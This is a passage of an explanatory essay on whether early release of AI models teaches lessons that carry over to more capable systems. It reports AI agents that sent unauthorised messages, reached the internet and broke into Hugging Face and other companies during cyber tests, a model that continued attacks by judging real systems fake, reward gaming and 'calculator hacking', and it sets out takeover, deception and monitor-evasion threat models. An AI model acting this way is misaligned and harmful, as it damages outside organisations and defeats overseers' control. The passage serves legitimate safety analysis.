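User feedback from earlier releases probably also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

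*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) identifies a less direct version of the same risk, in which release could shape the next model in ways its developers did not choose. People tend to publish the AI answers that work for them, and developers later train new models on text from the web. The researchers proved that fine-tuning only on successful answers is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning with a hidden reward. In a simulation with a small model and three kinds of planning puzzle, the model solved more than twice as many puzzles after five generations as at the start. The researchers warn that users' choices could reward behaviour that conflicts with safety training, but they did not test this, and a computer program rather than real users picked the successful answers in their experiment.

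### Predicting faults from real conversations

If tests miss faults because they don't resemble real use, developers can build tests from real use. Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They took conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Graders counted 20 known kinds of misbehaviour in the replies to predict how common each would be after release, and an automated audit searched for new kinds. After release, the researchers checked the predictions by running the same graders on real conversations.

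The method was good at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. Among faults whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it got the direction right 84% of the time across all categories. In the categories where the researchers could compare it with one of OpenAI's existing tests, which uses prompts on which earlier models had failed, the new method was right 92% of the time and the existing test 54%. The new method's predicted frequencies were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

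The simulation did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that each fault would be as common in the new model as in the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the baseline on only 11 of 20 faults and was no better overall. Many of the rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2, which favored the baseline. Where the rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was more accurate on 8 of 11 faults.

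The method's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulated and live systems, which they think engineers can reduce. Their audit, applied in retrospect to GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, would have found it before release. They knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT from these releases, so the audit has succeeded in only one such case, and the fault was fairly common.

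Simulated conversations also largely solved the problem of evaluation awareness, which occurred at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. AI agents, which act through software tools, are harder to simulate because their actions change the systems around them. To simulate them, the researchers used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had another model imitate the tools' responses. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, once the imitating model had access to records such as the original code.

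Outside researchers can do some of this too. With WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the method correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. Its frequency estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data.

Other companies are building similar tests. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, simulates conversations with its customer service agents before releasing them to customers. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes. The bank caught failures in how agents used their tools, but it still bases its deployment decisions on results with real customers. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the company's researchers have measured how easy it is to distinguish their audits from real deployment, and have tried giving the auditor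 real deployment resources to make the audits more convincing.

This work weakens the case for releasing each new model to learn about it, because developers can use conversations with the previous model to predict many of the next one's faults. They still need some released product to supply the conversations. The method also works worst on the faults that would be most worrying in a near-AGI system. Old conversations won't prompt a model to use an ability that earlier models lacked, and Williams and colleagues accept that a million conversations will probably miss a very rare catastrophe. Graders also often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and later models may reason less openly.

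### The failures of 2026

The most serious failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened before release. The break-in at Hugging Face began in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May, during a training run for an unreleased research model. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet without permission, and in late May an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. But the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, did not see how significant that activity was. They fixed the affected service, and cybersecurity tests resumed.

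During those tests, between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the stolen credentials to be cancelled and heard that they already had been.

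Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised OpenAI's report as describing several warning signs that the company had missed and failed to act on. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what OpenAI missed in May and June therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself.

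OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents by the next day. In each, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it access.

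Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company and reached several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model compromised another company but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. In August, while gathering records for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, from January and involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

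Anthropic initially called the three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It withdrew that judgment after a fuller review. When investigators replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

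Anthropic then built such an exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Whenever the models caused severe harm, they had written that the situation was at least partly fake. Models in the Apollo and OpenAI experiments behaved better when they recognised a test, but here believing in a test seems to have made harm more likely. A test like this may overstate the danger, since the models were right that it was a simulation. But the real incidents show the risk that a model will wrongly decide it is in a test and attack real people's systems.

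Companies also caught some faults during training, before those faults did any known harm outside the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. The report also mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online, which the institute reported on 4 August.

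| Case | Stage | Who noticed | How long it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | Public use | Users and OpenAI | About two days after full release | Withdrawal, flattery tests, power to block releases over behaviour |
| Claude Mythos Preview gaming its rewards, February 2026 | Training | Anthropic | Within about three days of training | Training rolled back and tasks altered |
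| Early Claude Opus 4.6 break-in, January 2026 | Testing | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | About seven months | Live monitors and stricter rules for outside testers, introduced after all four Claude break-ins |
| Three other Claude break-ins, from April 2026 | Testing | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about three months | The same measures, with new tests for this behaviour |
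| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, May to July 2026 | Training, then testing | An OpenAI team saw early signs; Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | About two weeks for the early signs; eight days from the intrusion to OpenAI's alert | Stronger isolation, required monitoring, clearer rules for stopping a run |

All the 2026 cases in the table took place in training or testing, so developers could learn from them without a release. However, Anthropic found its models' break-ins only after it had released some of the models responsible. These models damaged outside organisations during tests, so withholding a model did not make it harmless. No case in the table arose in ordinary internal use, although the OpenAI agents did get into the company's own research systems.

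The tests asked models to carry out cyberattacks, ran many thousands of times, and left out safeguards that protect public products, so the failures in them do not show that testing is more dangerous than release in general. When OpenAI later recreated the conditions, it found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Anthropic says that the filters on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents. If the companies are right about their own products, the failures clustered in testing partly because protection was weakest there.

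Users and OpenAI noticed the flattery within days, while Anthropic took months to find its break-ins. That difference may owe more to the kind of problem than to release, since anyone can see flattery in a conversation, but an intrusion can go unnoticed even by its victim. Monitoring would have been a better way than release to catch intrusions sooner. OpenAI estimates that if its current monitors had been running on the July tests, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

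Anthropic's discovery also depended on OpenAI's public disclosure. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the company had started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic learned the lesson because OpenAI published a failure, which OpenAI could do without releasing the model. Release is still the better way to learn what people do with AI, including how many will confide in a chatbot and which attacks criminals think are worth paying for.

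## Do lessons from weaker systems hold for much more capable ones?

A developer that removes flattery from a chatbot or tightens security on its test servers learns something about its current models. In the break-even rule, k is the share of those lessons that still holds for far stronger models. Critics were telling OpenAI that this share would be too small before the company published its case for early release.

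In early 2023 Altman sent Nate Soares a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and Soares later published his comments along with blunter versions. Soares did not think that deploying weaker systems first would help with the problems he expected people to have only one chance to solve. The policy struck him as a rationalisation for continuing enjoyable work on stronger models. He pointed out that developers can also learn from existing systems through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In his blunter version he wrote that no leading developer was on track to acquire what was missing.

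Soares also expected sharp changes largely unrelated to any company's release schedule, so he doubted that continuous deployment would smooth them out. He guessed that early AGIs could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and he compared giving everyone equal access to them to putting a nuclear bomb in every household. He agreed with much else in the draft, including Altman's promise to treat the risks as existential. In the published text, Altman still relied on "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". Soares had the impression that Altman had loosened some wording but hadn't changed his mind on their main disagreements.

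These comments mostly record a disagreement. Soares later set out the argument behind it with his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### Before and After

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into two periods. In the Before period, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and people can experiment on them. In the After period, a superintelligence could kill everyone if it preferred to, and nobody would survive to learn from a failure. Developers have to do alignment work in the Before period that will still hold in the After period.

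Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that lessons from weaker systems might not hold because a weak system has no realistic chance of taking over, so its good behaviour does not show what it would do if it had one. They imagine someone who wants to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country, and first makes him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. The townspeople are watching Bob and can still throw him out, so the trial is weak evidence of how he would behave with an army.

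Researchers could try to convince a weaker system that it has a real chance to seize power, then watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this would test a system gullible enough to be fooled, with pretend weapons, whereas a stronger system would have found or built its own way out and would understand it in detail. Researchers could instead study a model's internal states and predict how it would act if the chance were real. Their prediction would depend on a theory of how the model thinks and another of how that changes from one generation to the next, and nobody could have tested either theory in conditions where a model really could seize power.

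In a later essay, *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky (2026) accepts that experiments on weak systems teach something but asks whether they teach enough. NASA built the Mars Observer probe with experience from earlier missions, tests on the ground and an exact knowledge of the relevant physics. It lost contact in 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA would have failed sooner without its earlier lessons, but it still had not learned enough.

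Another of his examples is relevant to the hope of correcting a system after release. Engineers designed the Viking 1 lander so they could repair its software by radio from Earth. In 1982 they sent a software update for its battery that accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, including one to fix the mistake.

Commenters on the essay objected that such analogies show only that a problem of this kind can be very hard. Yudkowsky also uses the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that failed to stop Germany in 1940. One commenter replied that Germany also had only one attempt, and it succeeded. Others quoted Paul Christiano, who expected people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Yudkowsky could accept that and still think it would fall short. Another commenter concluded that the two sides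 must disagree about how much learning transfers to more capable systems, and that the essay doesn't establish how much does.

### When is there only one try?

Succeeding on the first try is not always difficult. Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water has only one chance to be right about whether it is poisoned. People also landed on the moon successfully on the first try, after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough. The specific worry about AI is that no safe practice will be similar enough, for example because AI systems actively work against researchers' attempts to learn their motives.

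Carlsmith ties the "first critical try" to the moment when AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. After that, people's safety no longer rests on AI being unable to take over, but on its choosing not to. The change may be gradual, with each new system having a better chance of success than the last, and people might not know when they had passed the critical point. Carlsmith distinguishes four forms of the advantage, some of which he thinks people could avoid creating.

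| Form of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | How hard it is to avoid, in Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without other agents' help | Possible to avoid, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to any one agent |
| Coordination | A group of agents acting together | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to keep others in check |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seeking power at about the same time, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication between agents is not enough |
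| Long-term correlation | Many agents seeking power over a longer period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term form, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Early release affects these forms differently. If it keeps rival developers and defenders close behind the leader, it could make a unilateral advantage less likely. But wide use also puts agents into companies, infrastructure and armies, and the more of the world's power is exercised through them, the more damage a coordinated or correlated failure could do. Carlsmith thinks it is difficult to avoid such advantages while deploying superhuman agents throughout the economy. OpenAI's agents exchanged unauthorised messages before the Hugging Face break-in, so developers cannot assume that agents will have no way to coordinate.

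### How learning from failure breaks down

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if this method works for AI, people will probably survive, so those who want to reduce the risk should study the cases in which it fails. His argument is about where researchers should work and does not show that failure is likely.

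Some faults stay hidden until a system is strong. Deception is the obvious cause, and Cold Takes' essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes a related difficulty, the King Lear problem, in which people deciding how much power to hand over can only observe how others behave before receiving it. Wentworth adds that a fault can stay hidden without deception because nobody thinks to look for it. In his example, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and its owner shares the plans online without asking whether the design could easily become a bomb. Leaded petrol also worked as intended. Its release did reveal the damage, but only after decades of large-scale use that no laboratory could have reproduced, and by then the harm had spread.

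A commenter on a later debate made the argument about deception more precise. Suppose that AI systems above some capability level X can reliably hide their aims, and that takeover becomes possible at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study deception only in systems below X, but their methods must work on systems up to Y. The deceptive systems they catch will also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that hide their aims badly.

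Other faults seem to disappear because developers have trained away only the symptom. Wentworth compares this with an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, and customers have the same problems as before. He makes the same criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. It fixes some faults but also favours whatever faults the raters overlook. Training on users' ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, which was easy to see, but developers would have no warning of a fault that survived because raters could not see it.

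Wentworth considers the objection that companies hide problems from themselves all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century abilities. He also quotes Christiano's distinction between persuading a voter to support a candidate, which someone can learn by trial and error, and helping the voter work out whether he should. Trial and error improves what people can measure, so more attempts will not bring them closer to what they want if they cannot measure it.

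Capabilities can also jump too quickly for people to fix problems before the next system arrives, even if they see exactly what is going wrong. Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line to show that a continuous process can still be too fast to respond to. German troops crossed the border one unit after another, but France could not rebuild its defences between the first and the second. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI will pass quickly through human level, which would leave little time to study systems that are useful and still correctable.

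Slowing development would help most against a sudden jump in capability. It would also give people longer to find faults like the danger in leaded petrol. It would help much less if a system successfully hides its aims or a developer keeps training away symptoms, because the evidence would still be misleading however long people studied it.

### The reply: each system resembles the next

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, rejects the division into Before and After. He argues that AI abilities have grown continuously, though exponentially, and that different skills pass the human level at different times. In his view, developers reason from each generation to the next, after watching which alignment methods held up across all the earlier ones, and never have to reason directly from a chatbot that gives away a drug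 recipe to a system that could conquer the world. He adds that the people defending against dangerous AI also get stronger, because they have AI too.

Barak also expects hidden faults to show. To give no warning, a model would have to hide its aims perfectly while still failing at other tasks, care only about taking over, and identify with later models closely enough to leave the attempt to them. He finds it much more likely that misaligned behaviour would grow between generations and cause increasingly large accidents. If people still failed to prevent a catastrophe, they would have missed many chances, perhaps by explaining each accident away. He accepts that if AI systems throughout the world's infrastructure all turned malicious at once, they could cause human extinction.

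In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), Barak wrote that he doubts any safety method that shows no signs of working on present models, because he thinks future models will be similar to them.

One reply to Barak's post argued that continuous progress does not remove the gap. At some point people can no longer observe failures and learn from them, and methods still have to generalise past that point however small the steps are. Another commenter added that even a monitoring method improved after many caught failures gets its first real test when a system can take over. Barak's reasoning is strongest where each step resembles the one before it, but a small increase in ability may make takeover possible and so greatly increase what a system stands to gain from misbehaving.

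When Barak asked what evidence would change his opponents' minds, a commenter proposed a test that people can apply now. Developers should get today's models to almost zero failures on alignment tests, with no deleted codebases or lying in written reasoning, for example. No developer has met that standard. Barak could fairly cite the fact that Anthropic's newer models do better than Mythos 5 on the exercise the company built after its break-ins, but they still caused severe harm in about a third of runs. Another commenter warned that if developers aim for zero, researchers may mistake a falling failure rate for progress when they are only training away the visible failures.

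Defenders of gradual progress also expect present systems to help align their successors. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith writes that his picture of how people might solve alignment emphasises automated alignment research. OpenAI has a version of this plan. According to a post by their colleague Rob, Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with it and describe it as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, though they praised the company for stating a plan at all. Developers will have far more options than they have now if systems about as good as human researchers exist for several years before much stronger ones, but they may have little time to use those options if the interval is a few months.

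*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, asks more narrowly whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in situations like those it was trained on, and iterate carefully until it accepts correction everywhere. The essay leaves the question open, though its author thinks an attempt to build a superintelligence this way would probably fail.

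### Is progress gradual?

The answer depends on what people measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's figure of 14 for the period since September 2024. On this measure, the best released models have improved at a steady rate.

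Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve completely, are evidence against assuming that lessons from weaker systems will hold. At its release in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% at the start of September. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, also tested Astra with OpenAI-designed software for managing its working memory, and it scored 99.9%. A developer who used the March results to predict what models could do by autumn would have greatly underestimated them.

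Both results can come from the same steady progress. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, a single error ruins it, and each step succeeds with the same probability, p. The chance of finishing is p to the power of 20. (The figures illustrate the effect and do not describe how ARC-AGI-3 works.)

| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

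The modest improvement in each step takes the whole task from nearly impossible to usually possible. An index that averages many tests of varying difficulty smooths out such jumps, because different tests jump at different times. A dangerous ability that also needs many steps in a row, such as breaking into a network and staying undetected, could be almost absent in one generation of systems and common in the next. That would weaken the case for Barak's expectation that failures will grow gradually. Developers could still anticipate the jump if they measured success on the separate steps.

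METR's work on time horizons shows a similar pattern. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reports a smooth trend, with the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It cautions that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks, and that it had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Even with a smooth trend, the next step was hard to predict. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra found that progress had overtaken her forecast within weeks. She no longer thought it very plausible that agents would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks by the end of the year.

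METR researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives a rate 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of it to the use of AI but called that figure uncertain, CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) reports.

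This does not contradict Epoch's steady line, because Epoch tracks the best released model from any company, while METR counted models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single step up with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders who rely on releases to follow AI progress may therefore notice an acceleration late.

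METR's design has an advantage over public benchmarks because its researchers saw unreleased results and interviewed staff. METR acknowledged that the design also has serious limits. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The rate could also rise further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than it would like. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap.

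If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's models still pass through the same stages, but each lasts half as long. When a safety team takes six months to understand a new model, the frontier used to move ahead by six months of progress in that time. At double speed, it moves ahead by a year of progress, measured at the old rate. Barak's argument requires both small steps and enough time to learn from each one. METR's result is not evidence against small steps, but it makes getting enough time harder. METR also saw no clear sign of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

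### Does safety work carry over?

All these measures track only ability. There is much less evidence about whether a safety method that works on one model works on the next.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its earlier models, meaning that overseers could less reliably detect unsafe behaviour from its written reasoning and actions. Much of what developers learned from those earlier models depends on monitoring. OpenAI's simulated conversations and live monitors both become less useful if a model's reasoning and actions reveal less. Such methods can lose some of their value in one generation even if nobody has done anything to defeat them.

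Comparing successive models can show the direction of change, but the decline may not continue, since developers may find a way to reverse it. The comparison also covers only unsafe behaviour that the testers knew how to recognise, so a fault that a model concealed completely would not lower its score. Still, the decline is the kind of visible, partial failure that Barak predicts, and OpenAI noticed and reported it while people could act on it.

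The evidence that AI can help is more encouraging. In an August 2026 study, automated researchers mitigated all ten targeted failures. Such an experiment can show that current systems are able to improve a model's behaviour on faults that people have already identified and can measure. Developers face many such faults, and if AI can deal with them, human researchers can spend their time on harder ones.

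A test on ten targeted faults cannot show that AI will find faults nobody has named. A lower failure rate alone also cannot show whether a repair fixed the cause or only hid the symptom, which is Wentworth's concern, so a convincing result would have to hold up in situations not used in the repair. Ten is also a small sample. Even if it were a fair sample of all faults, a method that worked on only three faults in four would have about a 6% chance of succeeding on all ten. Targeted faults are unlikely to be a fair sample, because people can only target faults they know about.

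Automation speeds up both capabilities and alignment research. METR found that Anthropic's staff mainly used AI as an assistant, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Even so, AI had probably caused most of the doubling in pace. The August study shows that AI can also do some alignment work, but there is no comparable estimate for safety research, so nobody knows whether alignment research has sped up as much as the capabilities research it has to keep up with.

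### Which lessons probably carry over

Lessons about people are the most likely to hold for more capable systems. Criminals wanted to run scams and companies wanted to copy their rivals' products before they had AI, and a stronger model will not change those motives. What a developer learns about how fraudsters split a forbidden request into harmless parts, or how a competitor clones a model, should remain useful. New abilities will attract new kinds of attackers, so any list of misuse patterns will be incomplete, but the known patterns should still apply.

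The principles of security practice probably carry over to more capable systems better than the details do. Isolating a system under test, limiting its credentials and keeping complete logs are sensible whatever its goals, and developers can do them without understanding those goals. Any particular barrier may fail against a stronger system, so the lasting lesson of the Hugging Face incident is to assume that barriers will fail and monitor for it, which is more useful than knowing how to fix one failure.

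Institutional habits do not depend on the model either. A company that has learned to stop a training run on a weak warning, give someone the authority to do so, and search its old records after a rival's accident can do the same with a stronger system. These habits may still break down if new generations of models arrive twice as fast, because the company will have less time to decide after each warning.

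Lessons about the alignment of the model itself are the least certain to carry over. Good behaviour in a system that could not have taken over is weak evidence of how a system that could will behave. Fixes made by training are hard to trust if the same training could have taught the model to hide the fault. Monitoring a model's written reasoning has already become less reliable. Some methods deserve more confidence than others, and the best available way to identify them is Barak's proposal to track which ones keep working across several generations of models. Even a method with a long record would not have been tested on a system that could take over.

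So k is probably high for some lessons and low for others, which a single figure can't show. This matters especially for early release, because the lessons we learn better from release than from testing are mainly about how people use and misuse AI. Those lessons should last, but they help more against misuse and disruption than against a system that escapes human control.

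## Do governments and the public act on small failures in time?

The case for early release depends on someone acting on its lessons before the dangerous systems arrive. A developer can add a test or a monitor within weeks, but laws, inspection agencies and public habits take longer to change, and developers can't change them on their own.

### Trial and error, and its limits

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for learning from small failures in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He compared two strategies. Anticipation means predicting harms and preventing them, usually through central regulation. Resilience means trying things, noticing errors quickly and recovering. According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he thought, prevention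 may do more harm than good, and people lose benefits they would have discovered only by taking risks. He also thought a society whose parts never face risks becomes unable to adapt to new dangers.

Wildavsky inferred from society's growing safety that the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that much of the improvement came from scientists and public health monitoring, which depended on governments that tried to anticipate harm. He also pointed out that the people harmed by an error are often not the ones who gain from the trial. Both objections also apply to OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, which is close to Wildavsky's. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

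Wildavsky knew that trial and error has limits. He and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate any difficulties they could not recover from. *Searching for Safety* therefore supports early release only while failures are survivable.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a different problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he thought people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, control is slow and expensive. One reason is that a successful technology acquires customers, employees and investors who want it to continue.

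Early release helps with only half of Collingridge's dilemma, because people learn about the harms sooner but the technology also gains supporters sooner. Collingridge's remedies included keeping several options open, choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Even a model that its developer can still switch off becomes harder to withdraw once hospitals and banks depend on it.

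### Aviation

Flying has become much safer as people have done more of it. A study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT, reported in Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*, found that the risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk roughly halved every ten years. The fatal accident rate of early jets fell even faster, from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than five in 1969, according to Boeing data quoted in Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*.

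Governments were slower to act. *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, a case history from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a committee's 1948 plan for safer air traffic control. Congress accepted the plan, but the responsible agency's funding fell in the early 1950s, and the military and civilian authorities disagreed about which navigation system to use. The United States had 80 mid-air collisions from 1950 to 1955, none between two large airliners. In 1955 an official report called the need for better air traffic management critical.

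On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, and all 128 people on board died. Within two months, officials had settled the dispute over navigation. President Eisenhower signed a law to modernise the airways in August 1957. Two more collisions, between civil and military aircraft, followed in spring 1958, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency that August, almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision and ten years after the original plan. Congress did not pass a law requiring airliners to carry collision-avoidance equipment until 1987, and airlines had until the end of 1993 to comply, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

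The investigation system made later, smaller failures more useful. International rules date from 1951, and Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that their only aim is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The United States set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) within the transport department in 1967. Congress made it fully independent in 1974 because an investigation might find fault with the department's own rules. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, the board has investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents. Across all forms of transport, recipients have carried out 82% of the recommendations it has closed.

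Even aviation's accident-reporting system works unevenly. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that governments completed only 63% of accident reports for 2019–2023 in line with international rules. In Africa, which had the highest accident rate, the figure was 19%.

*Searching for Safety* would predict much of this success, but aviation has unusual advantages. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points to standardised designs, competent operators, several layers of protection and close tracking of non-fatal failures. It also identifies three kinds of risk that societies have handled badly: those that work through newly discovered mechanisms, those that depend heavily on how people respond to a technology, and those that come from broad and poorly defined capabilities. Risks from general-purpose AI have all three features.

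### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. The drug injured more than 10,000 unborn children, many of whom had missing or shortened limbs. The injuries were obvious at birth, but the cause was not, because the mothers had taken the drug months earlier. The company withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, just over four years after it went on sale, when the paediatrician Widukind Lenz had linked it to the injuries.

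Thalidomide injured few American children, mostly because it never went on general sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. Yet the United States changed its law first. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and already had a bill before Congress when The Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962. President Kennedy signed a stronger version on 10 October, less than three months later. The new law required companies to show that a drug worked before selling it. Britain passed a comprehensive medicines law in 1968 and West Germany in 1976.

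After a failure, the 1962 law required more testing before release. Anyone who supports early release because it teaches lessons has to accept that the lesson may be to release later.

### South Korea after MERS

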